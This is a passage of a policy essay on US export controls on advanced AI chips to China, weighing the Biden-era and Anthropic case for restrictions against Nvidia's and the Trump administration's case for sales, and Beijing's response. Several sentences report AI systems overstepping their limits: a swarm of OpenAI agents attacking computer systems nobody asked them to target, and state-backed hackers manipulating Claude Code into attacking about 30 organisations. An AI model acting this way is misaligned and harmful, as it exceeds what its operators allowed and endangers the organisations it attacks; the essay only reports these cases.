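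The proposal on remote access would still matter, although BIS has already acted. The November rule depends on a link to the chips, and a court or a later administration could read the 2018 act more narrowly. A statute would settle whether BIS may control the renting itself, and BIS would no longer have to prove what a supplier knew when it shipped the hardware. The AI OVERWATCH Act would constrain the president more. Trump approved the H200 by announcement and suspended the affiliates rule in a bargain over rare earths. Either step would be harder if Congress could block it.

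## The case for keeping advanced chips from China

The November rule and the bills before Congress draw on an argument that Biden administration officials developed in 2022. Anthropic, which would gain from weaker Chinese competitors, has since become its most thorough advocate. Supporters say that a country's computing power limits the AI it can build, and that chips and chipmaking tools are the one input the United States can withhold. They expect powerful AI to strengthen an authoritarian state's army and police, so they want to widen the American lead now, before Chinese factories can replace what the United States withholds.

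### The largest possible lead

In a speech on 16 September 2022, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, abandoned the policy of staying only a couple of generations ahead of rivals, which he called a "sliding scale". For technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips, he said, "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible" (White House, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, 2022). BIS issued its first chip rule three weeks later.

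A sliding scale lets exporters sell last year's chip once this year's is out, but selling any chip, even an old one, works against Sullivan's new aim if it helps a Chinese laboratory. Trump in effect returned to the sliding scale when he allowed sales of the H200 but held back Nvidia's newer chips.

Sullivan also hoped that controls could degrade an adversary's forces over time, as well as guard secrets. He said that restrictions on Russia after it invaded Ukraine had forced it to put chips from dishwashers into military equipment. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a critical history, argues that the policy grew out of a broader worry that anyone might misuse advanced AI, and that this worry narrowed to China during 2021 and 2022.

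Tarun Chhabra, who handled technology on Biden's National Security Council, is now Anthropic's head of national security. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (2025), his December testimony to a Senate subcommittee, he repeated Sullivan's phrase and said that the Biden administration had acted too slowly. He urged senators to keep H200-class chips out of China, but Trump approved H200 sales there six days later.

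### Why compute comes first

In January 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for strong export controls in the *Wall Street Journal* (Amodei 2025), writing with Matt Pottinger, who had served with Spalding on Trump's National Security Council. Later that month Amodei had to defend the argument, when DeepSeek's models seemed to show that a Chinese laboratory could nearly match American ones for a few million dollars, which suggested that chips mattered less than he had claimed.

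His reply, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, starts from scaling laws, the finding that models improve smoothly as their developers use more compute for training. In his invented example, a model that costs 1 million dollars to train solves 20 per cent of important coding tasks, one that costs 10 million solves 40 per cent, and one that costs 100 million solves 60 per cent. A better training method acts as a "compute multiplier", so one that doubles efficiency cuts the cost of the 40 per cent model to 5 million. Companies then spend the same money to train a smarter model, because the extra intelligence is worth so much. DeepSeek's methods would therefore soon also help American laboratories, which had more chips to use them on.

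Amodei guessed that better methods were cutting the cost of a given ability about fourfold a year. Suppose two laboratories have equally good methods but one has a tenth of the other's compute. If its compute stays the same, it reaches its rival's present level after

log 10 ÷ log 4 ≈ 1.66 years

or about twenty months. A tenfold gap is a realistic assumption. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* used that figure for the two countries and thought the gap was growing.

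The measured lag of the best Chinese models in 2026 is about four to eight months, shorter than Amodei's curve implies. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May, attributes the difference to smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation. Chinese engineers may also get more out of each chip, and Amodei's curve may exaggerate how much extra compute improves a model. Only Anthropic's explanation supports tighter rules, so the case for them depends heavily on how much of the difference it accounts for.

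Amodei expected AI smarter than almost everyone at almost everything to arrive in 2026 or 2027 and to require millions of chips. DeepSeek reportedly had 50,000. He conceded that smugglers could hide $1 billion of trade, but thought they could hardly hide $10 billion and certainly not $100 billion. In the largest case Anthropic has since cited, federal prosecutors accused a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others of diverting $2.5 billion of servers. That is enough to equip a serious laboratory, but still far short of millions of chips.

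Compute also helps laboratories find better methods, because those with more chips can run more experiments. Anthropic expects this effect to grow as models take over more of the research.

### The one input Washington can withhold

Chhabra found China ahead or level on most of what a country needs to build frontier AI. In 2024 China added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity, over ten times what the United States added. Its grid keeps 80 to 100 per cent more capacity than it needs, against about 15 per cent in American regions. It trains more scientists and engineers, and its industrial base is more than twice as large. Chhabra said China "meaningfully lags only on compute". He called chips and the tools for making them the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap.

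Chhabra thought chipmaking tools mattered more than chips in the long run. A buyer can stockpile or smuggle chips, but a full set of tools yields new chips for years and is extremely hard to copy. The Netherlands and Japan make many of the essential machines, so he wanted allies to match the American rules and also cut off parts and repairs.

Chhabra's figures deserve some caution. He told the senators that the best American chips were about four times as capable as China's and that American designers' output was probably a hundred times larger, a combined ratio of 400 to 1. Five months later, Anthropic cited an estimate that Huawei would produce 4 per cent of Nvidia's total in 2026, or 25 to 1, falling to 2 per cent in 2027. The comparisons cover different years and firms, but a sixteenfold difference is a reason not to rely heavily on either. Chhabra also emphasised a "rare admission" by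 Xi in April 2025 that China lacked key core technologies, but Xi had complained publicly about dependence on foreign core technology since at least 2016.

### Soldiers, police and hackers

The original case for the controls was partly military. ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition* describes the concern that chips and chipmaking tools could directly strengthen the PLA. Anthropic reports that the PLA already buys DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. Sullivan has argued in *Foreign Affairs* that China has no meaningful separation between the military and civilian realms, so civilian breakthroughs go straight to the security services.

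Anthropic argues that dictators have always depended on large numbers of people to carry out surveillance and repression, and that powerful AI may remove this limit. It points to Xinjiang, where the authorities combine face recognition, biometric records and monitored communications. China built that system before the chip controls and without frontier models, so withholding chips now will not dismantle it. The worry is that better models could add to it, for example with software that reads and evaluates everything a population writes.

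Chhabra cites a hacking campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025. Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsored the hackers, who manipulated its programming tool, Claude Code, into attacking about 30 organisations. The AI carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. The campaign is good evidence of how a hostile government would use strong AI, but the hackers used an American model, so chip controls would not have stopped them. Chhabra therefore also asked for limits on access to models.

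Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected partners in April 2026, better illustrates the value of a lead. The model can find software flaws and chain them into attacks by itself. With its help, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Party could have used those flaws before anyone fixed them. Even a lead of a few months is valuable because it gives defenders time to fix flaws before attackers can exploit them.

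Amodei put the danger more crudely at Davos in January 2026, when he called the H200 sales "crazy" and "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", as Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026) reports. The comparison is weaker than his own argument about millions of chips, because a warhead has one use and a few are enough to change a war, whereas most chips will do commercial work and their danger grows with their number.

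### Why the hurry

Anthropic's May paper describes 2026 as probably the "breakaway opportunity" for American AI. The company thinks the United States could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if Washington closes the loopholes and stops distillation. Amodei's figures imply a lead of twenty months, which is within that range. In July Anthropic again asked for tighter controls, warning that distillation was helping its Chinese rivals close the gap quickly (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*).

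The urgency comes from recursive self-improvement, which could turn a temporary lead into a lasting one. But the expected decisive period has moved later. In January 2025 Amodei placed it in 2026 and 2027, the May paper pointed to 2028, and by September 2026 he was speaking of the next three to five years. Each delay weakens the case a little by giving Chinese chipmakers more time.

### Slowing down without falling behind

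In September 2026 Amodei gave the controls a new purpose. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) calls for pacing, or deliberately slowing the improvement of frontier AI so that safety work can keep up. He argued for this because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He believed that an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the chance of something going seriously wrong.

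In a passage that Shultz (2026) quotes in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, Amodei says that American companies can slow AI development only by the length of their lead over China. If they slow any further, he says, Chinese projects "will pull ahead", take the risks that American firms are avoiding and, if they survive them, gain the means to dominate democracies militarily. A lead of four to eight months is too short for a delay of a year or two. So he also asked Washington to block sales of powerful chips and chipmaking tools to China and to crack down on smuggling and remote access, as Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. According to Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), he expected these steps to widen the lead "significantly".

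The reasoning is sound as far as it goes, but a month of lead used for safety work no longer deters anyone. A laboratory that used its whole lead this way would be level with its Chinese rivals, in the neck-and-neck race that Anthropic warns against in its May paper. But if Chinese laboratories keep up partly by distilling American models, as Anthropic maintains, they would have less to copy if American progress slowed. Each month of delay would then shorten the lead by less than a month, and American companies could slow down more than Amodei allows.

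Chip controls only make a slowdown possible, and many of their supporters don't want one. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson said a moratorium would lose the United States its edge over China. Trump answered the essay with "whoever wins AI, wins", and Leavy (2026) agreed with him in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. If they prevail, American firms will use a longer lead to develop AI faster.

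In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, Amodei still wanted Washington to coordinate with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls", and he called a full stop infeasible and undesirable. *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reports that in December he said he would back a pause only as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China.

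### A narrower target than Spalding's

Spalding wants to separate the free world's institutions completely from the Party's influence. Sullivan spoke more narrowly of "a select few technologies" and named three families of them: computing, biotechnology and clean energy. Amodei wrote in 2025 that the goal was to keep China from military dominance and that everyone should share AI's benefits in science and medicine. Under this narrower approach, Americans can go on buying Chinese furniture and teaching Chinese students.

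Amodei's narrower case also needs less proof, because he only has to show what an authoritarian government could do with very powerful AI. Spalding has to show that the Party is carrying out a hostile plan, and his evidence for one is weak. They also disagree about which input is scarce. Spalding feared that China would win by collecting more data, while Anthropic lists plentiful data among China's strengths and still expects it to fall behind for lack of chips.

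The effort to restrict China's access has expanded from chips to tools, repairs, rented compute and the models themselves, because buyers who lose one route look for another. Chhabra sounds much like Spalding when he says that the Party seeks "run-the-table dominance", or when he compares looser chip rules to letting China into the World Trade Organization. Anthropic has barred majority Chinese-owned companies from using Claude anywhere in the world, which makes it harder to keep Amodei's promise that China will share the benefits of AI.

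### Retaliation and hostility

China has shown that it can retaliate. After Beijing restricted rare earths in 2025, Washington suspended its rule on the subsidiaries of listed companies as part of a truce. Chhabra warned senators against a "vise" in which America supplies its best technology while Party officials ration licences for minerals and magnets. He said even that arrangement would last only until China could make the technology itself. This is a good reason not to trade chips for magnets year after year, but it doesn't help a factory that runs out of magnets before new suppliers open, and that pressure seems to have influenced Washington in 2025.

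The damage to relations is harder to measure. *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (The News International, 2026) reports that China's foreign ministry accused Amodei of "fearmongering". A letter in The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), argues that he can't expect Beijing to negotiate after calling it a "grave danger". In *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (2026), Zhang translates a post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who feels that he must join a "cruel arms race" and especially doesn't want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. Liu is one engineer, and he blames competition between companies more than export controls. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) raises the graver possibility that an overwhelming American lead might tempt Beijing to move against Taiwan before it loses the chance.

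Supporters of the controls answer that the United States can compete hard with China and still talk to it. Anthropic says the prospects for engagement on safety are best when the American lead is large. Beall (2025) told a House committee that America should out-compete China while staying open to a narrow dialogue on superintelligence. Sullivan, on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, described policy in the later Biden years as "compete like hell" combined with intensive diplomacy to keep the rivalry from turning into conflict.

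The record gives Sullivan some support. After Biden tightened the chip rules in 2023, Xi still agreed with him in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Xi also agreed to an AI safety channel in the same month as Amodei's essay. But China banned exports of gallium and germanium to the United States the day after the December 2024 rule, and neither agreement required it to give up any AI capability. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) expects Beijing to refuse any pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and thinks Washington should use the threat of throttling China to bargain for a mutual slowdown. Anthropic likewise describes the lead as a source of leverage. Beijing will want something in return for slowing down, and Amodei has ruled out the obvious offer, a relaxation of the chip controls.

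## The case for selling chips to China

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder and chief executive, wants Washington to let Chinese companies buy American chips, though not the newest ones. He argues that a ban gives up a market the United States could hold, along with developers who influence which chips the rest of the world buys. David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, have made similar arguments. Nvidia would earn billions of dollars a year from Chinese buyers, and Sacks, a venture capitalist, kept some technology investments while he worked for the White House. But Palmer Luckey, whose company Anduril makes weapons rather than chips, takes the same view, Bolt (2026) reports in *Keeping NVIDIA Chips Out of China Could Be a Gift to Beijing*.

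### Why sales might keep America ahead

Huang compares AI to a five-layer cake, with energy at the bottom, applications at the top, and chips and models in between. In April 2026 he told the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel that the United States has to win every layer and shouldn't sacrifice its chipmakers to protect one model company, apparently Anthropic.

Huang's main argument is about developers. By his count, half the world's AI researchers are Chinese, and China contributes more open models than any other country. He argues that these models will run best on the chips they were built on, so buyers in India, Africa or the Middle East who download them will have a reason to choose American hardware if Chinese engineers use Nvidia's chips, or Huawei's if they use Huawei's. He therefore said that it would be "a horrible outcome for our nation" if DeepSeek released a model on Huawei first.

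Sacks judges the race by market share. He says the United States will have won if American technology has 80 per cent of the world market in five years, and lost if Huawei's chips and DeepSeek's models have that share instead, as he thinks it lost in 5G. Spalding concluded from 5G that America should keep Huawei out of its networks, while Sacks concludes that it should reach foreign customers first. Huang goes further and blames policy for driving American telecoms firms out of the world market. This is doubtful, because Lucent and Motorola lost their network businesses through commercial failure, years before Washington restricted Huawei.

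Sales to China also pay for research. In the year to January 2025, Nvidia earned about $17 billion in revenue from China, more than the roughly $13 billion it spent on research and development. Later that year it said it could have sold $8 billion worth of H20s in a single quarter without the April ban (Newsio, 2025). A ban sends some of that money to Huawei, whose engineers learn from each batch of chips and each customer complaint. Sacks defended the H20 sales in July 2025 as a way to blunt Huawei's bid for a larger share of the world market (Bloomberg Law, 2025, *Trump AI Czar David Sacks Defends Reversal of China Chip Curbs*). Lutnick wanted to stay one step ahead of what China could build while selling it the "fourth best" chip, so that its developers "get addicted to the American technology stack", meaning the chips and the software that runs on them (Rabello, 2025, *Lutnick*).

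These arguments assume that AI will develop slowly enough for market share to matter. Rhodium Group describes Huang and his allies as treating recursive self-improvement as one more step in the normal development of AI. AI already helps laboratories, but it has given none of them a permanent lead, and even a faster laboratory has to wait for experiments, electricity and factories. On this view, a lead of a few months is worth less than a market that might last for decades. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Accelerated Computing*, Huang complains that "doomers" frighten officials with science fiction, partly to raise money and capture regulators.

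Two analysts who do not sell chips, Ben Thompson of Stratechery and Dylan Patel, also doubt that the controls will work in the long run. According to a summary by ICLE, a law and economics research centre, they reason that if the most important advances take ten years or more, China will have its own advanced factories by then, and the controls will mainly have cost American firms revenue. Patel makes an exception for the case in which AI does something decisive soon. The two camps differ mainly on this point, since Amodei expects that to happen.

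### What ties a developer to Nvidia

Nvidia released its CUDA software in 2007 so that programmers could use its graphics chips for general calculation. AI developers now seldom write CUDA code themselves. They describe a model in PyTorch, a free toolkit that Facebook's engineers began, which passes each operation, such as multiplying two large tables of numbers, to a small program called a kernel. Nvidia has tuned these kernels for each of its chips. Another Nvidia library carries partial results between thousands of chips during training. Nvidia's software is free, but it works only on the company's own hardware, and its licence forbids users to translate compiled CUDA programs for other makers' chips.

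Huawei offers a counterpart to Nvidia's CUDA software called CANN, with an adapter for PyTorch, and a small standard model may run on it after a few changes. Moving a large model takes far more work. Engineers must rewrite any custom kernels, replace unsupported operations, and trace small rounding differences that can spoil a long training run. They must also retune the model for different memory and connections between chips, and find out why a cluster of thousands of unfamiliar chips keeps failing. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a model on Huawei's chips, run into persistent faults, and gone back to Nvidia's chips for training while still using Huawei's to run models.

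Dwarkesh Patel objected that Anthropic already runs its models on chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon. Huang replied that doing so takes a lot of work. Both points are right, and they limit the dependence argument. Switching away from Nvidia takes money and engineers' time, so the firms most able to do it are the big laboratories, which are also the ones that worry US officials. Most of that money and time also has to be spent only once. A laboratory that has learned to use Huawei's chips can keep using them, and models that write code are reducing the work needed to switch.

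Huang rejects comparisons with Tesla and Apple, which sold excellent products in China without preventing the rise of strong Chinese rivals. He says a driver can change car brands overnight, whereas people have kept using the x86 and ARM chip designs for decades. The distinction is fair, but Beijing is trying to replace x86 as well. The *Financial Times* reported in March 2024 that China's procurement guidelines required government agencies to phase out Intel's and AMD's x86 processors.

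### Leverage, armies and rival models

A supplier gains leverage from dependence only if it can threaten to stop supplying. Critics object that Washington has never used the dependence of China's AI developers to win anything. The nearest case came in July 2025, when Lutnick linked renewed H20 sales to a deal on rare-earth magnets, according to Trivium China's *Trump administration explains U-turn on H20 chip sales to China* (2025). But in that case Beijing was withholding the magnets, and Washington traded chips for them. It could bargain with the chips because of the ban.

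An older case shows that the threat can work. In April 2018 BIS barred American firms from supplying the Chinese telecoms company ZTE, which had broken sanctions on Iran and North Korea. ZTE stopped its main operations within weeks, and it paid a billion dollars and replaced its board to get its supplies back. The episode also weakened Washington's leverage, because it persuaded Chinese leaders that they needed suppliers Washington couldn't cut off.

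Beijing can also refuse to become dependent. After Lutnick's remark about addiction, which Chinese leaders found insulting, the authorities told technology companies to halt H20 orders, Tom's Hardware reports, citing the *Financial Times*. In December 2025, four days after Trump approved the H200, Sacks said that taking market share from Huawei had been "part of our calculation", but that the Chinese government had figured it out (Asianet Newsable). In the same interview he said of the Chinese, "They're rejecting our chips" (Advisor Perspectives, 2025). Huang told Stratechery that this didn't surprise him, and his answer to defeatists is that America may lose the market but shouldn't concede it. That is reasonable if Beijing declines the chips, since the offer then does little harm. But Beijing can also buy American chips while Huawei is short of them and stop when it no longer is, which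 would give China the compute without the dependence.

The objection that matters most to Congress is military. At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, Elizabeth Warren accused Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, of spending years boosting the company's profits at the expense of national security, and said she had never met an American who wanted the Chinese military to use American AI technology (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Huang had told CNN in July 2025 that China's army wouldn't rely on American chips, because Washington could cut them off at any time. If that risk would deter the army, it also gives Beijing a reason to steer other Chinese buyers away from Nvidia. The army could also benefit from the chips without buying them, if it can buy models that a private laboratory has trained on them.

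Dwarkesh Patel pressed Huang hardest on rival models, arguing that more compute would let a Chinese laboratory build something like Claude Mythos sooner and run more copies of it, and that a million automated hackers are more dangerous than a thousand. Huang answered that Anthropic had trained Mythos on a "fairly mundane" amount of computing capacity, which China already has in abundance. He said Chinese firms could make up for weaker chips by using more of them because they have plenty of electricity. He also called it "lunacy" to compare AI with nuclear weapons and said that the same logic would justify banning memory chips and electricity. He wanted American and Chinese researchers to agree on what not to use AI for.

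Huang's reply works if the danger begins at a level of compute that China has already passed. Dwarkesh Patel argued that every additional chip helps, which is plainly true for running copies of a model. David Feith, who worked on technology policy at Trump's National Security Council, points out that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly called limited access to advanced chips their main constraint. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2025) told Lutnick that the H20 was significantly better than anything Huawei could then make.

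Huang's own account of progress also counts against him. He said that Nvidia's Blackwell chips are 50 times as good as the Hopper generation, which includes the H200, though the transistors improved by only about 75 per cent. By those figures, design and software supplied a factor of

50 ÷ 1.75 ≈ 29

He meant this as proof that old factories needn't hold China back. But if most of the gain comes from Nvidia's designs and software, China benefits a great deal from buying them.

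Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, complained in 2025 that bulk orders from Tencent, ByteDance and Alibaba were straining the global supply of chips. Huang told Stratechery in 2026 that neither power nor chip supply had much slack and that "You couldn't double anything". When factories are full, a chip sold to China displaces one for an American buyer and brings in little extra money for research. Nvidia's revenue rose by about 65 per cent in the year to January 2026, though it was shut out of China for most of that year. The H200 rule's protection for American orders is meant to prevent such displacement, and in *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang accepts that America should get the best chips first and more of them than anyone else.

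Some critics share Lutnick's aim but disagree with him about how powerful the exported chips should be. In August 2025 the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) agreed that the world should run on American technology and proposed a rolling threshold, a limit that would rise only as China's own chips improved. The H200 would be a generous choice under such a rule, since Dwarkesh Patel put the performance of Huawei's 910C at between a third and a half of the H200's.

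### Charging for permission

The government lifted its ban on selling the H20 and H200 to China in return for a cut of the sales, 15 per cent on the H20 and 25 per cent on the H200. Supporters present this as a way for taxpayers to share in profits that exist only because the government allows the sale. In August 2025 Bessent called the H20 arrangement a "beta test" and suggested extending it to other industries. Economists have a respectable argument for a tax on risky products equal to the cost of the harm they do. But no one set the 15 and 25 per cent rates that way, and a fee doesn't make a chip any less useful to a military laboratory.

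The fee also weakens the rest of the case for sales. If Nvidia passes it on, American chips become more expensive and Huawei's more attractive. If Nvidia absorbs it, which its large margins allow, it has less money for the research that the sales are meant to fund. The government would collect 1.2 billion dollars a quarter on H20 sales of 8 billion, which is small relative to the federal budget but perhaps enough to make officials slower to refuse the next licence.

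### Renting under supervision

A compromise would keep the chips out of China but let Chinese firms rent them from large American cloud companies, such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. The American companies would earn the rent, and Chinese developers would keep using Nvidia's software. Unlike an exporter whose chips have already reached China, a cloud provider could check who its customers were, count the chips each one used, limit the size of training runs and cut off customers who broke the rules.

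Chinese companies clearly want to rent chips. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a $1.2 billion deal that gave Tencent access to 15,000 Nvidia B200 chips through a Japanese provider. At about 36,000 TPP each, those chips provide roughly 45 times the compute that BIS now treats as significant. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia. The November rule requires licences for such deals, so officials could create a supervised system by approving American providers and refusing others.

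Rhodium Group estimated how this would affect the compute gap, the ratio of US firms' available compute to Chinese firms'. It compared supervised renting with strict controls, under which Washington would also stop H200 sales.

| Year and Chinese chip production | Gap with supervised renting | Gap with strict controls |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 7 to 1 | 12 to 1 |
| 2030, if production grows slowly | 5 to 1 | 17 to 1 |
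| 2030, if production grows fast | 3 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

For a given American total, supervised renting would leave Chinese firms with about 3.4 times as much compute in 2030 if their own factories struggle, but only 1.7 times as much if the factories do well. The proposal would therefore have a smaller downside for the United States if Huang is right that China can make its own chips than if he is wrong. In both scenarios, Rhodium Group assumes that Washington first stops smuggling and unregulated renting.

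A provider that rents out chips can see how many a customer uses, but often not what the resulting model is for. Once the customer has downloaded the model's weights, no one can shut it down. Renting chips for running models is easier to control than renting them for training, because the provider can cut off access.

### Bessent against Lutnick

By November 2026 the administration was divided over enforcing its existing rules. *Inside Bessent's Situation Room confrontation with Lutnick over China chip security* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reports, citing sources, that on 5 November Bessent asked Lutnick in the White House Situation Room why Commerce hadn't put Megaspeed on the Entity List, and Lutnick said he would look into it. A Commerce spokesperson denied that any such conversation took place. The same sources said that Lutnick had spent a year undoing other officials' efforts against Megaspeed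 because he feared escalating the trade war. Commerce hadn't added any companies to the list in more than a year.

Bessent then criticised the Commerce Department in public. "Commerce has the pen," he said, referring questions about the delay to Lutnick's officials (Lotz, 2026, *Bessent puts Megaspeed heat on Lutnick*). The secretary of state, Marco Rubio, and the trade representative, Jamieson Greer, joined him in pushing for the rule on remote access, which Commerce had resisted (*US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China*, 2026). Trump wouldn't choose between them, saying that one "wants to be friendly with China" and the other "wants to have a blow-up with China".

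Lutnick's fear of a trade war is a different argument from Huang's. A government that believes sales create dependence can still punish companies that break the rules. The dependence argument requires it to, because a buyer who can get chips illegally doesn't need to fear losing a licence. Huang has moved closer to the enforcers' position. In May 2025 he said there was no evidence of diversion, but in December 2026 he told the senators he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia's chips (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). *Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings* (2026) reports that the company now promises to make smaller cloud providers verify who their users are and where they are. It also reports that Nvidia's board reinstated Huang 11 days after he resigned.

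The Senate committee has authorised a subpoena for Lutnick in case he doesn't appear voluntarily on 17 December. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that while Huang was away, Nvidia stopped selling AI chips to China even though Washington had approved the sales. Rhodium Group expects Trump to keep wavering between the two camps, partly because he fears Chinese retaliation, while Beijing continues building its own industry.

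## How Beijing sees the contest

The Chinese government has also kept American chips out of China. CNews, a Russian trade publication, reported in *Парадоксы мировой чиповой войны. Сотни тысяч дефицитных GPU Nvidia зависли в Гонконге* (2026) that hundreds of thousands of Nvidia's H200s lay idle in Hong Kong in early November 2026 because officials in Beijing would not let them into the mainland. Chinese AI companies wanted the chips, and Washington was willing to license them. Beijing's officials see dependence on American suppliers as a danger to the state and believe the United States has been trying to hold China back for decades.

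### Containment, in official words

China's State Council Information Office set out the government's case at length in *China's Position on Some Issues Concerning China-US Economic and Trade Relations*, a white paper issued in April 2025, during a tariff war. The white paper calls China the world's largest developing country and accuses Washington of stretching national security to cover ordinary commerce. It complains that American controls on chips and AI models sort countries into tiers and deprive developing countries, including China, of the right to advance technologically. This was a fair description of the diffusion rule, which was still on the books and divided the world into three groups.

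In March 2023 Xi Jinping told a group of political advisers that Western countries led by the United States were pursuing all-round containment, encirclement and suppression of China. The best evidence for his view is Jake Sullivan's call, six months earlier, for the largest possible American lead in a few technologies, including those that China's planners are counting on for future growth.

The white paper is less convincing when it blames the chip rule of October 2022 for that year's falls of 23 per cent in Chinese imports of American semiconductors and 17.9 per cent in imports of American chipmaking equipment. The rule was in force for less than three months of the year, so it can explain only part of either fall. The paper's point about TikTok is stronger. In the trade agreement of 2020, each government promised not to pressure the other's companies to transfer technology, and Congress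 later ordered TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app's American business or lose access to the American market. American lawmakers were worried about data and propaganda, but they still made market access conditional on giving something up, as Washington accuses Beijing of doing.

Officials repeated these charges in 2026. In July the Commerce Ministry dismissed American complaints about distillation as "AI hegemony" with no basis in fact or law, according to *China urges U.S. to stop threatening sanctions against Chinese AI firms* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua. When BIS restricted remote access in November, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called it economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", meaning American law applied to other countries' trade, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). *China strongly opposes US restrictions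 on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026), in the state-run tabloid Global Times, reported that the Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures.

### Embargoes before 2018

Chinese officials say the exclusion began long before Trump's first tariffs, and the history largely supports them. The United States banned almost all trade with China from 1950 to 1971. In 1952 the Western allies set up a China committee alongside CoCom, and for five years they banned the export of more goods to China than to the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union supplied Chinese industry instead until 1960, when it withdrew its engineers and left many projects unfinished. Mao's government made self-reliance a policy, and Chinese scientists tested an atomic bomb in 1964.

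Washington relaxed its export controls on China in the 1980s, when it wanted the country as a counterweight to the Soviet Union, and sold it military helicopters. It stopped arms sales after the Chinese army killed protesters in Beijing in 1989. In 2015 BIS refused to let Intel supply processors to upgrade Tianhe-2, then the world's fastest supercomputer, because it believed China used such machines for nuclear weapons research. A year later Chinese engineers unveiled a faster computer, Sunway TaihuLight, with processors designed in China. In May 2018, weeks after the American ban on supplying ZTE, Xi told China's leading scientists that the country could not get core technologies by asking, buying or begging for them.

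Chinese firms spent four decades buying, licensing and studying Western technology, so the West did not shut China out entirely. By the white paper's own figures, China took 17.2 per cent of American chip exports in 2024 and paid 7.1 billion dollars for the use of American intellectual property in 2023. But China could seldom buy the best equipment and could never be sure of supply during a dispute. Those two facts are enough to make self-reliance a reasonable security policy.

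### The tools of self-reliance

Under Made in China 2025, planners wanted Chinese firms by 2025 to supply 70 per cent of the core components and basic materials used in the country's industries. Kaiser Kuo, host of The China Project's podcast episode *The myths and realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion program* (2023), recalls that the plan gave arguments to Americans who wanted stricter export controls. Chinese officials stopped using the name around 2019 but kept the policy.

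The government funds the chip industry mainly through the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, known as the Big Fund, which buys shares in companies such as SMIC. The fund raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024, a total of roughly 95 billion dollars. Local governments also run smaller funds.

The five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 sets priorities that ministries and provinces turn into budgets and targets. It is the first in at least a decade to make technological self-reliance a major goal, according to the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper owned by Alibaba, which needs AI chips for its cloud business. The *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan*, in EUCLERA's English translation, promises "unconventional measures" to achieve breakthroughs in chips, machine tools, basic software and other fields. It aims for research spending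 to grow by more than 7 per cent a year, or at least 40 per cent over the five years. It also promises that the government will buy more products developed in China.

The AI Plus programme is meant to spread AI through the whole economy. Premier Li Qiang announced it in March 2024, and in August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, set a target of more than 70 per cent adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. The plan covers science, industry, consumption, public well-being, government and international cooperation. Officials want AI to breed crops, help balance the power grid, tutor pupils and assist with diagnoses in local clinics. They also want to use it in "public security management", a kind of use Anthropic warns about.

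The programme suits a country short of advanced chips, because a clinic or a factory can often manage without the best model. In *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, a state-media report by Tao (2026), the telecoms analyst Xiang Ligang conceded that the gap between the top American and Chinese models could last for quite some time, but he thought China could still match or beat the United States at making practical AI cheap. The planners have not given up on the frontier, though, since they also mention paths towards general AI and studies for very large computing clusters.

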